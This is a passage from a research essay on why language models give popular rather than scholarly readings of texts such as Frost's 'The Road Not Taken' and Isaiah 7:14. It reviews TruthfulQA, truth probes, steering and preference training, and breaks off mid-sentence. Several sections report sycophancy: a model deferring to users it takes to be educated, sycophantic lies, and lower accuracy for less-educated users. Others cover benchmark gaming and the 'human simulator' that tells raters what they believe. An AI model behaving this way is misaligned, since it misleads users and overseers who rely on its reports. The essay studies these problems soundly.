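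The best-known evidence for the frequency explanation is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. *TruthfulQA* uses the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that is highly likely given a model's training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

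The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The 58% overstates how well the model did, because "no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The frequency explanation predicts this, because a model that learns its training text better also learns the misconceptions in it better.

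Lin and colleagues had dropped some questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the low scores could have reflected difficulty with odd phrasing. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on the trivia. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, so the misconceptions seem to have caused most of the low scores.

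These results are now out of date. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 follow-up by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Even base models seem to improve with size, which frequency alone would not predict, although it is unclear whether this holds when they write their own answers. Assistants also do much better than base models of similar general ability, so post-training seems to move them away from popular errors.

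High scores on this test call for some caution. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. On the newer two-choice version, *Judging by the Cover* reports 68.9% from six surface cues, such as whether an answer opens with a negation. The benchmark's creators found little sign that models were exploiting the flaw in the original version, but they acknowledge that developers may use TruthfulQA as a target in post-training. A model that no longer repeats the superstition about mirrors could still give the popular reading of a poem if no developer thought to correct that reading.

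TruthfulQA also covers only settled errors. It counts a claim as false if it is true only within a belief system or tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities". By that standard, the Church's reading of Isaiah 7:14 would presumably be an imitative falsehood, which assumes that the question is a historical one.

Researchers could test directly whether frequency explains the default answer by using a model whose training text is public. They could count the passages that support each reading of several dozen texts. If the popular reading dominated default answers just as much when most passages gave the scholarly reading, that would count against the frequency explanation. Frost's poem would be a good candidate, because the correction to its popular reading is now so common.

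### Guessing who is writing

Training text comes from many kinds of writer, and the wording of a question carries information about which kind is likely to be answering it. If the model's answers follow that information, the probability of a reading is a weighted average:

P(reading | question) = Σ P(writer | question) × P(reading | writer)

The sum runs over kinds of writer. Suppose there are only two, general writers and critics. General writers give the equal-roads reading of Frost's poem 10% of the time, and critics give it 90% of the time. A plain question puts 80% of the weight on general writers, so the chance of the scholarly reading is

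0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

Now suppose the question includes a word that critics are eight times as likely to use. The odds that a critic is writing rise from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, and the chance becomes

⅓ × 0.1 + ⅔ × 0.9 ≈ 0.63

The gap is 37 points, even though neither kind of writer knows any more than before. The formula assumes that the wording of the question affects the answer only by changing the guess about who is writing. That assumption fails if a word in the question also hints at the content of the answer, as "retrospection" does for Frost.

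Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed a similar explanation for true and false statements. They suggest that reliable writers share enough features for a model to learn a "truthful persona" that extends across subjects. To test this, they trained a probe on the internal activations of Alpaca, an early assistant, as it processed TruthfulQA questions. Before Alpaca began its answer, the probe predicted better than chance whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65%.

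Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others. Its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't help. Since the training answers had no bearing on the test questions, they conclude that Alpaca had switched to a persona it already had.

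The evidence is weaker than those gains suggest. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. The researchers also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may have partly learned to deny whatever a question assumes.

In a toy experiment where they could control the writers completely, researchers trained a small model on arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and each equation carried a label for its writer. Some writers mostly used the true meanings and others mostly the false ones. Probes could read both the right and the wrong result from the model's activations, whichever writer's label preceded the equation. The model had apparently worked out both results and then selected one to suit the writer. Real questions don't come with such a label, and in real text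 one answer may be harder to work out than the other.

*ChatGPreachT* (Patheos, 2024) describes a similar result from a version of ChatGPT that McGrath built to write sermons. He told it to draw on biblical scholarship and emulate the best sermons. Its first sermon on the Samaritan woman in John 4 gave her multiple "failed marriages". McGrath thinks she had most likely been widowed several times, but the model wrote that version only after he told it so. The first sermon seems to have followed the instruction to emulate sermons rather than the one to draw on scholarship.

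Writers adapt to their readers, so what a model picks up about the user could also affect its answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA when the biography described someone with little education. On science exam questions the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's was not statistically significant. The larger drops on TruthfulQA might mean that the models fell back on popular answers for these users, since every TruthfulQA question offers one. But the models also did better on the science questions overall, which may explain the difference. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures.

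*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, a forum post, reports an experiment that directly changed the model's estimate of the user. In each conversation, Llama-2-13b-chat had solved a school arithmetic problem correctly, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. The experimenter shifted the model's internal activations in the direction associated with either more or less educated users. A shift of the same size in a random direction made no difference. After a commenter objected that deferring to skilled users might be sensible, the experimenter also tested cases in which the model was wrong and the user was right.

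| Adjustment | Accepts a wrong correction | Accepts a right correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% | 24 points |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 points |
| Towards "less educated" | 39% | 64% | 25 points |

The model deferred more to users it identified as educated, and almost stopped distinguishing right corrections from wrong ones. The experiment tested one old model on arithmetic, and measured its responses to contradiction rather than its default answers. The result supports the claim that assumptions about the user affect answers, but it gives no reason to expect that a user who sounds educated will get the scholarly reading. A model might simply agree with a professor who insisted that the Hebrew word in Isaiah means "virgin".

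To test the writer explanation on texts, a researcher could keep the question fixed and vary only cues unrelated to the text, such as spelling, the user's job or the kind of website where the question appears. If the reading stayed the same, that would count against the explanation. Ahuja and colleagues' results on allegories are already some evidence against it, since giving models the role of a newspaper critic barely helped five of the seven. But that could be because newspaper critics don't usually look for hidden historical events.

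### Preference training

When developers train an assistant on human ratings, highly rated answers become more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no more correct, which they call *typicality bias*. They write the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the response really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model gives it, used as a measure of how typical the response is. The number α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

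Training seeks a high average reward but applies a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible trained model, π\*, has a known form:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Substituting the reward into this formula turns the typicality term into another power of π_ref. The noise is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels, leaving

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

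The algebra is correct. If raters consider two responses equally good, the last factor is the same for both, and training just raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose the power is 3 and the base model gives the popular reading 60% of the time and the scholarly reading 40%. Then 0.6³ is 0.216 and 0.4³ is 0.064, and dividing each by their sum gives about 77% for the popular reading and 23% for the scholarly one, even though raters judged neither to be better.

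To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct and checked which response in each pair was rated more helpful. They got 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when it went from one standard deviation less typical than the other response to one standard deviation more typical.

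Those figures can't go into the formula unconverted, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates them using the *average* log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so 0.57 becomes 0.0057. An α of 0.57 gives a power of 3 when β is about 0.285. With the same β, an α of 0.0057 gives a power of only 1.02, which changes the 60/40 split to 60.2/39.8. The ratings therefore support the direction of the effect but not its size.

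The same reading can also be worded in different ways. Suppose the popular reading's 60% is spread over six wordings with 10% each, while the scholarly reading's 40% is split between two wordings with 20% each. Cubing those probabilities cuts the popular reading's share to 27%. On this theory, preference training favours the most typical *wording*, so it helps the popular reading only if people express it in fairly uniform language, as they may well do in graduation speeches about Frost.

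Raters' preference for accuracy can also outweigh the bias. In the 60/40 example, the scholarly reading would become the default if raters valued it above the popular one by more than about 1.2β. They may well value accurate answers that much when the question is about mirror superstitions, which they can look up, and this would fit assistants' better TruthfulQA scores. But a rater who has never read Frost's critics has no reason to give the scholarly reading extra credit.

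Raters may seem to prefer familiar text partly because they prefer competent writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that very improbable text is often defective. Its main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing when it acts as a judge. So even if preference training narrows what a model writes, it may not give the model all of the raters' preferences.

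According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that training on example answers preserved variety but a common form of preference training reduced it. After the preference training, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions each got answers that all meant the same thing. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can make a model's answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and data.

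A model whose answers become less varied could settle on either the popular reading or the scholarly one, so the loss of variety doesn't show which reading will remain. To test whether preference training favors the popular reading, researchers could ask one model the same questions about texts at three stages: as a base model, after training on example answers, and after preference training. If the popular reading is no more common after preference training than just before it, preference training isn't the cause. The base model would need a suitable opening to continue, because base models did badly on LALA's bare questions.

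### Brevity

A user who wants two sentences on Frost will probably get one reading. The nearest evidence comes from prompts that ask for several answers instead of one. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that a model asked for one joke about coffee gives its most typical joke, but has to give others as well when asked for five. The paper's method also asks for the probability of each joke, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers worked about as well. On simple questions with many right answers, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model covered 6% of the right answers with one answer, 48% with up to ten and 89% with up to fifty.

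Some of that increase is inevitable, since one answer can't cover many possibilities. But it also shows that the model had many answers it would have left out if asked for only one. An interpretation takes more space than a joke or the name of a state, and the historical reading of Isaiah 7:14 requires explaining at least a war and a Hebrew word. The model may therefore be more likely to leave out a second reading than a second joke or state.

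But brevity can't explain why a short answer gives the popular reading. "It's about how people justify their choices afterwards" is about as short as "It's about going your own way". In the 77/23 example, a model with room for one reading gives the popular one in 77% of answers and the scholarly one in 23%. With room for two, it could give both every time and still open with the popular reading in 77% of answers. Longer answers would then close the gap if any mention of the scholarly reading counts, but wouldn't change it if only the opening reading counts.

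You can test whether a model leaves out the scholarly reading for lack of room just by asking a plain question with different length limits, say 30, 150 and 600 words. If the scholarly reading is as rare at 600 words as at 30, lack of room isn't the reason.

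## What the gap shows about latent knowledge

Suppose a model gives the popular reading of Frost's "The Road Not Taken" by default and the equal-roads reading when asked what critics hold, and that control questions have shown it isn't just inventing departures from the popular view. It is tempting to conclude that the model knew better all along. But at least three explanations fit those answers:

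- *Ranking*: the model represents the scholarly reading as the better one but gives the popular one anyway.
- *Cataloguing*: the model has stored what critics say and what general readers say, and represents neither as better. The prompt determines which of the two it gives.
- *Construction*: the model has stored no scholarly reading of this poem. The request suggests that the obvious interpretation is wrong, and the model works out a plausible alternative from the text and from its general knowledge of how critics write.

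The gap may have different explanations for different texts. A model might rank the correct title of Frost's poem above "The Road Less Traveled", list the readings of Isaiah 7:14, and construct a reading of a story that very few critics have discussed.

To test whether a model ranks the readings or only catalogues them, a researcher can ask which one the text supports better, without mentioning critics or general readers, and vary the cues about who is asking. The model should keep choosing the scholarly reading if it ranks them, but if it only catalogues them, it should switch between the scholarly reading for a user who mentions a seminar and the popular one for a user who mentions a graduation speech. The researcher needs to word the question several ways, because asking what a text "supports" sounds academic and could make the model answer as a critic would.

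When a model gives a scholarly reading on request, it may be recalling published criticism or constructing a new reading. Details that nobody could work out from the text help distinguish the two. For example, a reader of "The Road Not Taken" can see that the roads are alike, but not that Frost described the sigh as "a mock sigh" in a letter. A model that has stored the criticism should produce some details of this kind, while a constructed reading will lack them or include invented ones. Newly written texts test whether a model can construct a reading, because it has no stored reading of them to recall. GPT-5 mini must therefore have constructed its interpretations of Ahuja and colleagues' new allegories, though it drew on stored knowledge of history.

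If a model already ranks the possible readings of a text when it answers a plain question, its activations should show some sign of that preference. If it constructs the scholarly reading only when asked, there is no such preference to find before then. Asking the model to compare two readings doesn't show which is happening, because a capable model could work out which is better after being asked. This is one reason to look at a model's activations as well as its answers.

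### Reporting a view and judging it

If a model answers that most Hebraists take *'almah* to mean a young woman, this shows that it has information about Hebraists' views, but not that it treats those views as correct. An atheist can likewise state the Church's teaching on the virgin birth accurately without accepting it. The difference matters when the model reports a majority view, but hardly at all when it reports that scholars have settled that a reading is an error.

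Cases in which specialists changed their minds would test whether a model can report a view without endorsing it. Suppose scholars credited a poem to one writer until a manuscript showed that someone else wrote it. A model with this ability would name the second writer when asked who wrote the poem, and the first when asked what scholars believed before the manuscript was found.

Models seem to represent what people believed separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to distinguish true statements from false ones and another to distinguish statements that people of a past era believed from statements that were false for that era. The two probes use nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activations, so a statement's score on one does little to predict its score on the other. A catalogue of readings would need a similar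 separation between who holds a view and any judgment of whether it is right. The paper also cautions that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

### Measuring unexpressed knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured whether models store more facts than they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, score all the answers, and count the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

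K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all correct–incorrect pairs

If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and random scores would give a K of about 0.5 on average. K depends on the scoring method. *External* scoring uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as the probability that it would produce an answer or that it would call the answer correct if shown it. *Internal* scoring can also use the model's activations. On this definition, a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method gives a higher K than every external method.

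The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in the versions tuned to follow instructions, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which music label represents an artist, and who wrote a book. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
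2. A different model compared each answer with the recorded one and marked it correct or incorrect.
3. The researchers added the recorded answer to the list if the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of questions on average.
4. They scored every answer externally and internally. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with a wrong answer from the same model.

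In one example, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
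| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of a correct answer and a wrong one. Gemma would usually answer "BMW", and its probabilities of producing each answer put only three pairs in the right order. The probe put all eight in the right order, so K is 1. But the probe gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and gave "Volvo" only 8%. K can be 1 despite these low probabilities because it measures only whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones.

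The probe gave a higher K than the best external method for all three models on all four types of question. Its K was 40% higher on average (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5), but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external method was always to ask the model whether a given answer was correct, so these models recognised facts better than they produced them.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model had produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the recorded answer a probability below 1%. Sampling a model's answers many times can therefore miss information that its activations contain.

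These figures don't mean that the models had latent knowledge of most of the answers. Even when the researchers made sure the true answer was on the list, the probe's top choice was correct for 32.0% of questions, compared with 21.2% for the model's single best guess. The probe's training may also have helped it in a way unrelated to knowledge. Its correct examples all matched the dataset's wording, while its wrong examples came from a setting that makes odd answers more likely, so it could partly have learned to prefer answers that look like tidy database entries, as the added answers did. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also had to rank the added answers above tidy wrong ones such as "BMW".

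Hidden knowledge in this sense is narrower than the latent knowledge that a gap can reveal. When a model gives the scholarly reading after an explicit request, the information was accessible and was only missing from the default answer. Gekhman and colleagues studied information that may be hard to extract even when the question is clear. Their models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the large differences among them make it risky to apply the 40% figure to current assistants.

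### Redefining K for readings

Every question in *Inside-Out* has one correct answer, so using K on Isaiah or Frost requires first deciding what counts as correct. One way is to ask which reading most critics, or most general readers, hold. If the group has a majority view, the answer can be checked, and K is the share of pairs in which a reading the group holds scores above one it doesn't. There is no agreed answer key for which reading the poem supports best, so on that question the share of pairs in which the scholarly reading beats the popular one measures the model's preference, not its knowledge.

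Suppose a researcher writes five short readings of Frost's poem. Two give the scholarly reading, two give the popular one, and the fifth is a decoy that sounds learned but that no critic holds. A model gives them these hypothetical scores.

| Reading | Do most critics hold it? | Do most general readers hold it? | Does the poem support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roads were alike, and the speaker will say otherwise (scholarly) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
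| His later story will contradict what he saw (scholarly) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The poem praises going your own way (popular) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Being different made his life better (popular) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The fork stands for two schools of painting (decoy) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

K is 6/6 on the question about critics, where both scholarly versions outscore the other three readings, and on the question about general readers, where both popular versions outscore the other three. But on the question about the poem, the scholarly versions beat the popular ones in only two of four pairs. The model can identify each group's reading but has no consistent preference between them, as cataloguing predicts. If it ranked the scholarly reading higher, the preference would be close to 4/4 and would stay there when the cues about the user changed.

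The decoy helps identify construction because a model that is only guessing what critics might say may be unable to tell the decoy from what they do say. If the decoy outscored both scholarly versions on the question about critics, K would fall to 4/6.

A single poem is weak evidence, so the researcher would average over many texts. The answers being compared should be similar in length, because longer answers usually have lower probabilities. K should exclude pairs that set one critic's reading against another's in a live dispute, such as Lentricchia's bleak conclusion and Richardson's reply, because specialists hold both readings.

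The researcher could also repeat the question about the poem, using a probe to score each reading from the model's activations. If the model's outputs showed no preference but the probe consistently scored the scholarly reading higher, that would be evidence that the model ranks the readings internally. However, a probe trained on readings, with the scholarly ones labelled correct, may learn only to recognise scholarship. It would be better to train the probe on settled facts and then apply it to readings, but this works only if the model represents truth in much the same way in both.

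### An early attempt to steer models toward the truth

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to find a representation of truth in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and use it to change the model's answers. They trained a separate probe on each *attention head*, a small component that passes information between words, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. The researchers then chose the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activations in the direction associated with true answers as the model wrote each word.

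An intervention that shifts a model's internal activations doubled the combined truthfulness and informativeness score of Alpaca, an assistant built on LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Shifting LLaMA's activations in a random direction barely changed its score. But a few worked examples in the prompt helped LLaMA more than the intervention did. When each method had the same share of TruthfulQA to learn from, the examples raised LLaMA's score from 30.5% to 49.5%, and the intervention raised it to 43.5%.

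The appendix includes 16 questions about misquotations, which resemble the entrenched errors people make about famous texts. When asked who said "Only the dead have seen the end of war", LLaMA originally answered Plato. After the intervention, it said that people often credit Plato but that the line appears in none of his works. It did not name George Santayana, who is TruthfulQA's reference answer.

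According to the study's labels, four answers in this set went from false to true and two from true to false, a net gain of two, while three stayed true and seven stayed false. Some of the labels are generous. One answer labeled as staying true first attributed a quotation correctly to Marianne Williamson, then changed the author to Marian Wright Edelman. For one of the four improvements, the question was what Mark Twain had said about false reports of his death, and the new answer was that he never claimed to have died.

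Some of these changes look like a general shift toward doubt. Before the intervention, LLaMA correctly quoted Dorothy's line to Toto about no longer being in Kansas. Afterward, it had her say "Toto, I have no comment on your question." Li and colleagues found that stronger interventions made such non-answers more common. But the intervention also raised accuracy slightly, by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points, on three tests that required a choice among given answers, so doubt isn't the whole explanation.

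The Plato answer also doesn't show that LLaMA ranked the correct attribution higher all along. The model may have stored both the popular attribution and the standard wording of websites that correct misquotations, and the intervention may have made that wording more likely. One could test this by asking about lines that Plato really did write. If the model's answers questioned those attributions too, its answer about the war quotation would be weak evidence of any knowledge about that line.

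### How far truth probes carry over

Later results are mixed on whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks, although those trained on one set of factual questions tended to work on other sets.

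Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specialised representations of truth. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fictional world, or by common ethical standards. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But they worked poorly on *sycophantic lies*, where the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. There they scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes did about as badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so a general signal existed even though training on a single type did not find it.

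The fictional statements are the closest to literature. They include facts such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor, which resemble facts about what a poem says, such as "the two roads were worn about the same," rather than interpretations, such as "the poem is about self-deception." Because the fictional probe also works on ordinary facts, a high score for "Isaiah foretold the birth of Christ" might mean only that the statement is true within Christian teaching, as Frodo's journey is true within the novel. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested interpretations.

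Probes can also fail on difficult statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on harder ones. In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it misclassified almost every negated statement, but by the middle layers it handled negation well. Probes became unreliable when judging a statement required several steps, such as counting how many cities on a list were in Germany. Judging the historical reading of Isaiah 7:14 also takes several steps, since it depends on the meaning of a Hebrew word, the date of a war and what would have reassured Ahaz. Asking the model to assess correctness changed the directions the probes found, so even a measurement of activations can depend on the prompt.

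The training labels pose a more basic problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that if the true answer and the expected answer are the same in every training example, nobody can tell which one a probe has learned to detect. A probe that favours the equal-roads interpretation might therefore be detecting what a teacher would expect to hear.

Steering results have also become more modest since 2023. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it assigned probabilities to right and wrong answers. Most of the specialised truth directions made the model slightly more confident in right answers it already favoured, but had little effect when it initially favoured the wrong one. If a model favours the popular reading, this kind of steering may not bring out the scholarly one.

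### Reporting a representation or predicting a person

A model trained to satisfy human judges may learn to give the answer the judges believe, even when it represents something else internally. Christiano, Cotra and Xu analyse this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) by imagining a vault where an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The system could predict that footage only if it somehow represented the tampering, so its developers would like to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

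Developers who want an AI system to report a diamond's location can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two ways of answering would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* converts the system's own representation of the diamond's location into terms people understand. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching camera footage of the diamond would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool people, which is when the answer matters most. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this analysis, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

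The same problem could arise with the war quotation. If the people rating a model's answers think Plato said it, a human simulator will learn to say Plato even if the model has stored good evidence that he didn't. Hiring classicists as raters would probably correct the answer, but the model could still be predicting what its raters believe.

An explicit request can't distinguish the two ways of answering, because "What do specialists hold?" is a question about what people believe, and even a perfect direct translator would answer it by describing specialists. A large gap between elicited and default answers is therefore compatible with both ranking and cataloguing. To find out whether a model does more than describe specialists, a researcher would need a question on which specialists are wrong and the model has the evidence to recognize it. Such questions are hard to find, because somebody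 first has to discover the specialists' mistake.

The comparison with the vault also has limits. The diamond is either there or not, and Plato either wrote the line or didn't. But there may be no fact about what Frost's irony amounts to, so even a direct translator might have no answer to report.

### What a gap proves

If the gap remains after control questions and checks for invented scholarship, the model has stored information that its default answers leave out. For example, the question "What do specialists hold that 'The Road Not Taken' means?" doesn't mention that the roads are equally worn. If the answer does, that detail must come from the model, unless the model has searched the web or the prompt includes the poem. On the ranking and cataloguing explanations, the stored information includes the scholarly reading itself. On the construction explanation, it may be only the poem's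 wording, some relevant history and a general grasp of how critics argue.

A gap doesn't show that the model believes the scholarly reading. Whether the model believes it depends partly on what "believe" means for a language model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's *default belief* as a position that the ordinary assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks consistency by asking each question five times. On this definition, a model that always gives the popular reading by default believes it, even if it can describe the critics' view well. The study discarded questions that the assistant answered wrongly by default, because it was testing lies about things the model clearly knew. Discarded questions that the model consistently answered wrongly would be the most relevant here.

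A gap does not show concealment either. To conceal the scholarly reading, the model would have to represent it as better and withhold it for some reason, such as to please the user. Ordinary causes, such as the audience the model assumes or the length of its answer, could produce the same omission. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) studied cases in which probes and outputs disagree. One example is a model that answers yes when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer. The paper attributes many of these mismatches to different ways of arriving at a prediction inside the model, not to an intention to say something it "knows" to be false. A default answer about Isaiah could likewise differ from an elicited one without the model hiding anything.

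If a model shows no gap, that doesn't prove it is ignorant of the scholarly reading. It may already give that reading both by default and when asked. If it never gives the reading, the request may have been badly worded, a web search may have returned the wrong sources, or a base model may have treated the question as text to continue. The model might still pick the reading out of a list, complete the opening of a scholarly note, or give the answer in another language, as models did when they named Popov in Russian. If it fails at all of these, ignorance becomes the more likely explanation.

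## Which reading the default should give, and what instructions can change

Developers have to decide what the default answer should be before they can tell whether it needs changing. In reply to a plain question, a model could give the popular reading, the scholarly reading, or a short answer that includes both and identifies who holds each.

### The case for the popular reading

People often ask about a text to find out how others will take it. Someone choosing a poem for a graduation needs to know that the audience will hear "The Road Not Taken" as praise for independence. A parent explaining an Advent reading to a child may want to know what Isaiah 7:14 means in the Church's teaching before learning about its historical background in the war of 735 BC.

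In court, the popular reading can be the correct answer, because a specialist's definition doesn't help a judge who is looking for the ordinary meaning of a contract. Chatbots' answers to such questions change with the format of the prompt. This is a reason to distrust chatbots as a way of finding the ordinary meaning, but it doesn't mean judges should stop looking for it.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", in which Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT. A model answers yes to some prompts and no to others. But the paper argues that even a perfectly reliable model would have a problem, because "landscaping" can mean improving how land looks, maintaining it or modifying the environment, and there may be no single ordinary meaning to report. A judge who chooses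 one of these meanings has to defend the choice in public, and later courts can reject it.

Religious communities don't always have a single reading either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn about AI "fatwa engines" and "digital rabbis" that reduce a tradition's many views to one ruling.

The popular reading is also a poor default for someone who already knows it. Many people who ask what Frost's poem means have probably heard the last lines quoted in a speech, and they can't ask for a scholarly reading they don't know exists.

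### The case for the scholarly reading

Perhaps the best argument for giving the scholarly reading by default is that users may not know to ask for it. A user who wants the popular reading of Frost's "The Road Not Taken", the one heard in graduation speeches, knows enough to request it, but a user who has never noticed that the two roads were equally worn doesn't know there is another reading to request. Specialists have also checked the text's wording, language and date, so their reading is more likely to be accurate about these.

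But a model can be accurate about the text and still misread what the user was asking. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *normative smuggling* for an answer that replaces the user's criteria with the model's and presents the result as neutral. A model would do this if it told a Christian asking about scripture that the verse is about a child born in the reign of Ahaz, or told a student of ancient history that it is about Jesus.

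One company's choice of reading also reaches many people. Models are cheap and always available, so people take all sorts of questions to the same system, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that people treat its polished replies as final more readily than they would another person's opinion. Early choices can become hard to undo. If a model translates a deliberately ambiguous phrase using words that have only one meaning, and later editions adopt that wording, readers may never learn that the original was ambiguous. Something similar happened to Isaiah 7:14 when Matthew relied on the Greek translation's word for a virgin.

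### The case for naming both

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a model gives only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, so that people skip the discussion in which they would normally settle or contest its meaning. They accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. They also exclude terms that have one clearly correct sense, so their argument doesn't cover settled errors such as the wrong title for Frost's poem.

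Their literary example comes from a Khan Academy chatbot's tutorial on F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*. Gatsby gazes across the water at a green light at the end of Daisy's dock. When asked about the light, the chatbot replied that it "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy". Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this answer treats an open symbol as settled, when students could have learned something by puzzling over it.

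The word "my" suggests the chatbot was speaking as Gatsby, which makes this an elicited answer, and Gatsby can reasonably say what the light means to him. But the role limits what a student can learn. At the end of the novel, the narrator, Nick, connects Gatsby's wonder at the light with the Dutch sailors who first saw America. A chatbot that stays in character can't mention that reading, because Gatsby is dead by then.

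Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, reaches a similar position from hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. Razeghi wants systems to present contrasting readings by default when the evidence supports more than one, and illustrates this with a program that gives three readings of a Shakespeare sonnet: a romantic one, a political one about power and gender, and one that questions whether the poem has a fixed meaning.

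Razeghi counts two readings as different only if they reach different conclusions that matter to the user, rest on different evidence or start from different assumptions. By this standard, "some critics complicate this view" isn't a second reading. Each reading should open with a sentence or two stating what it assumes. A reading with neither support in the sources nor a stated assumption should be labelled "hypothesis".

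Naming both readings makes an answer longer, but not by much. For Isaiah 7:14, a model could write:

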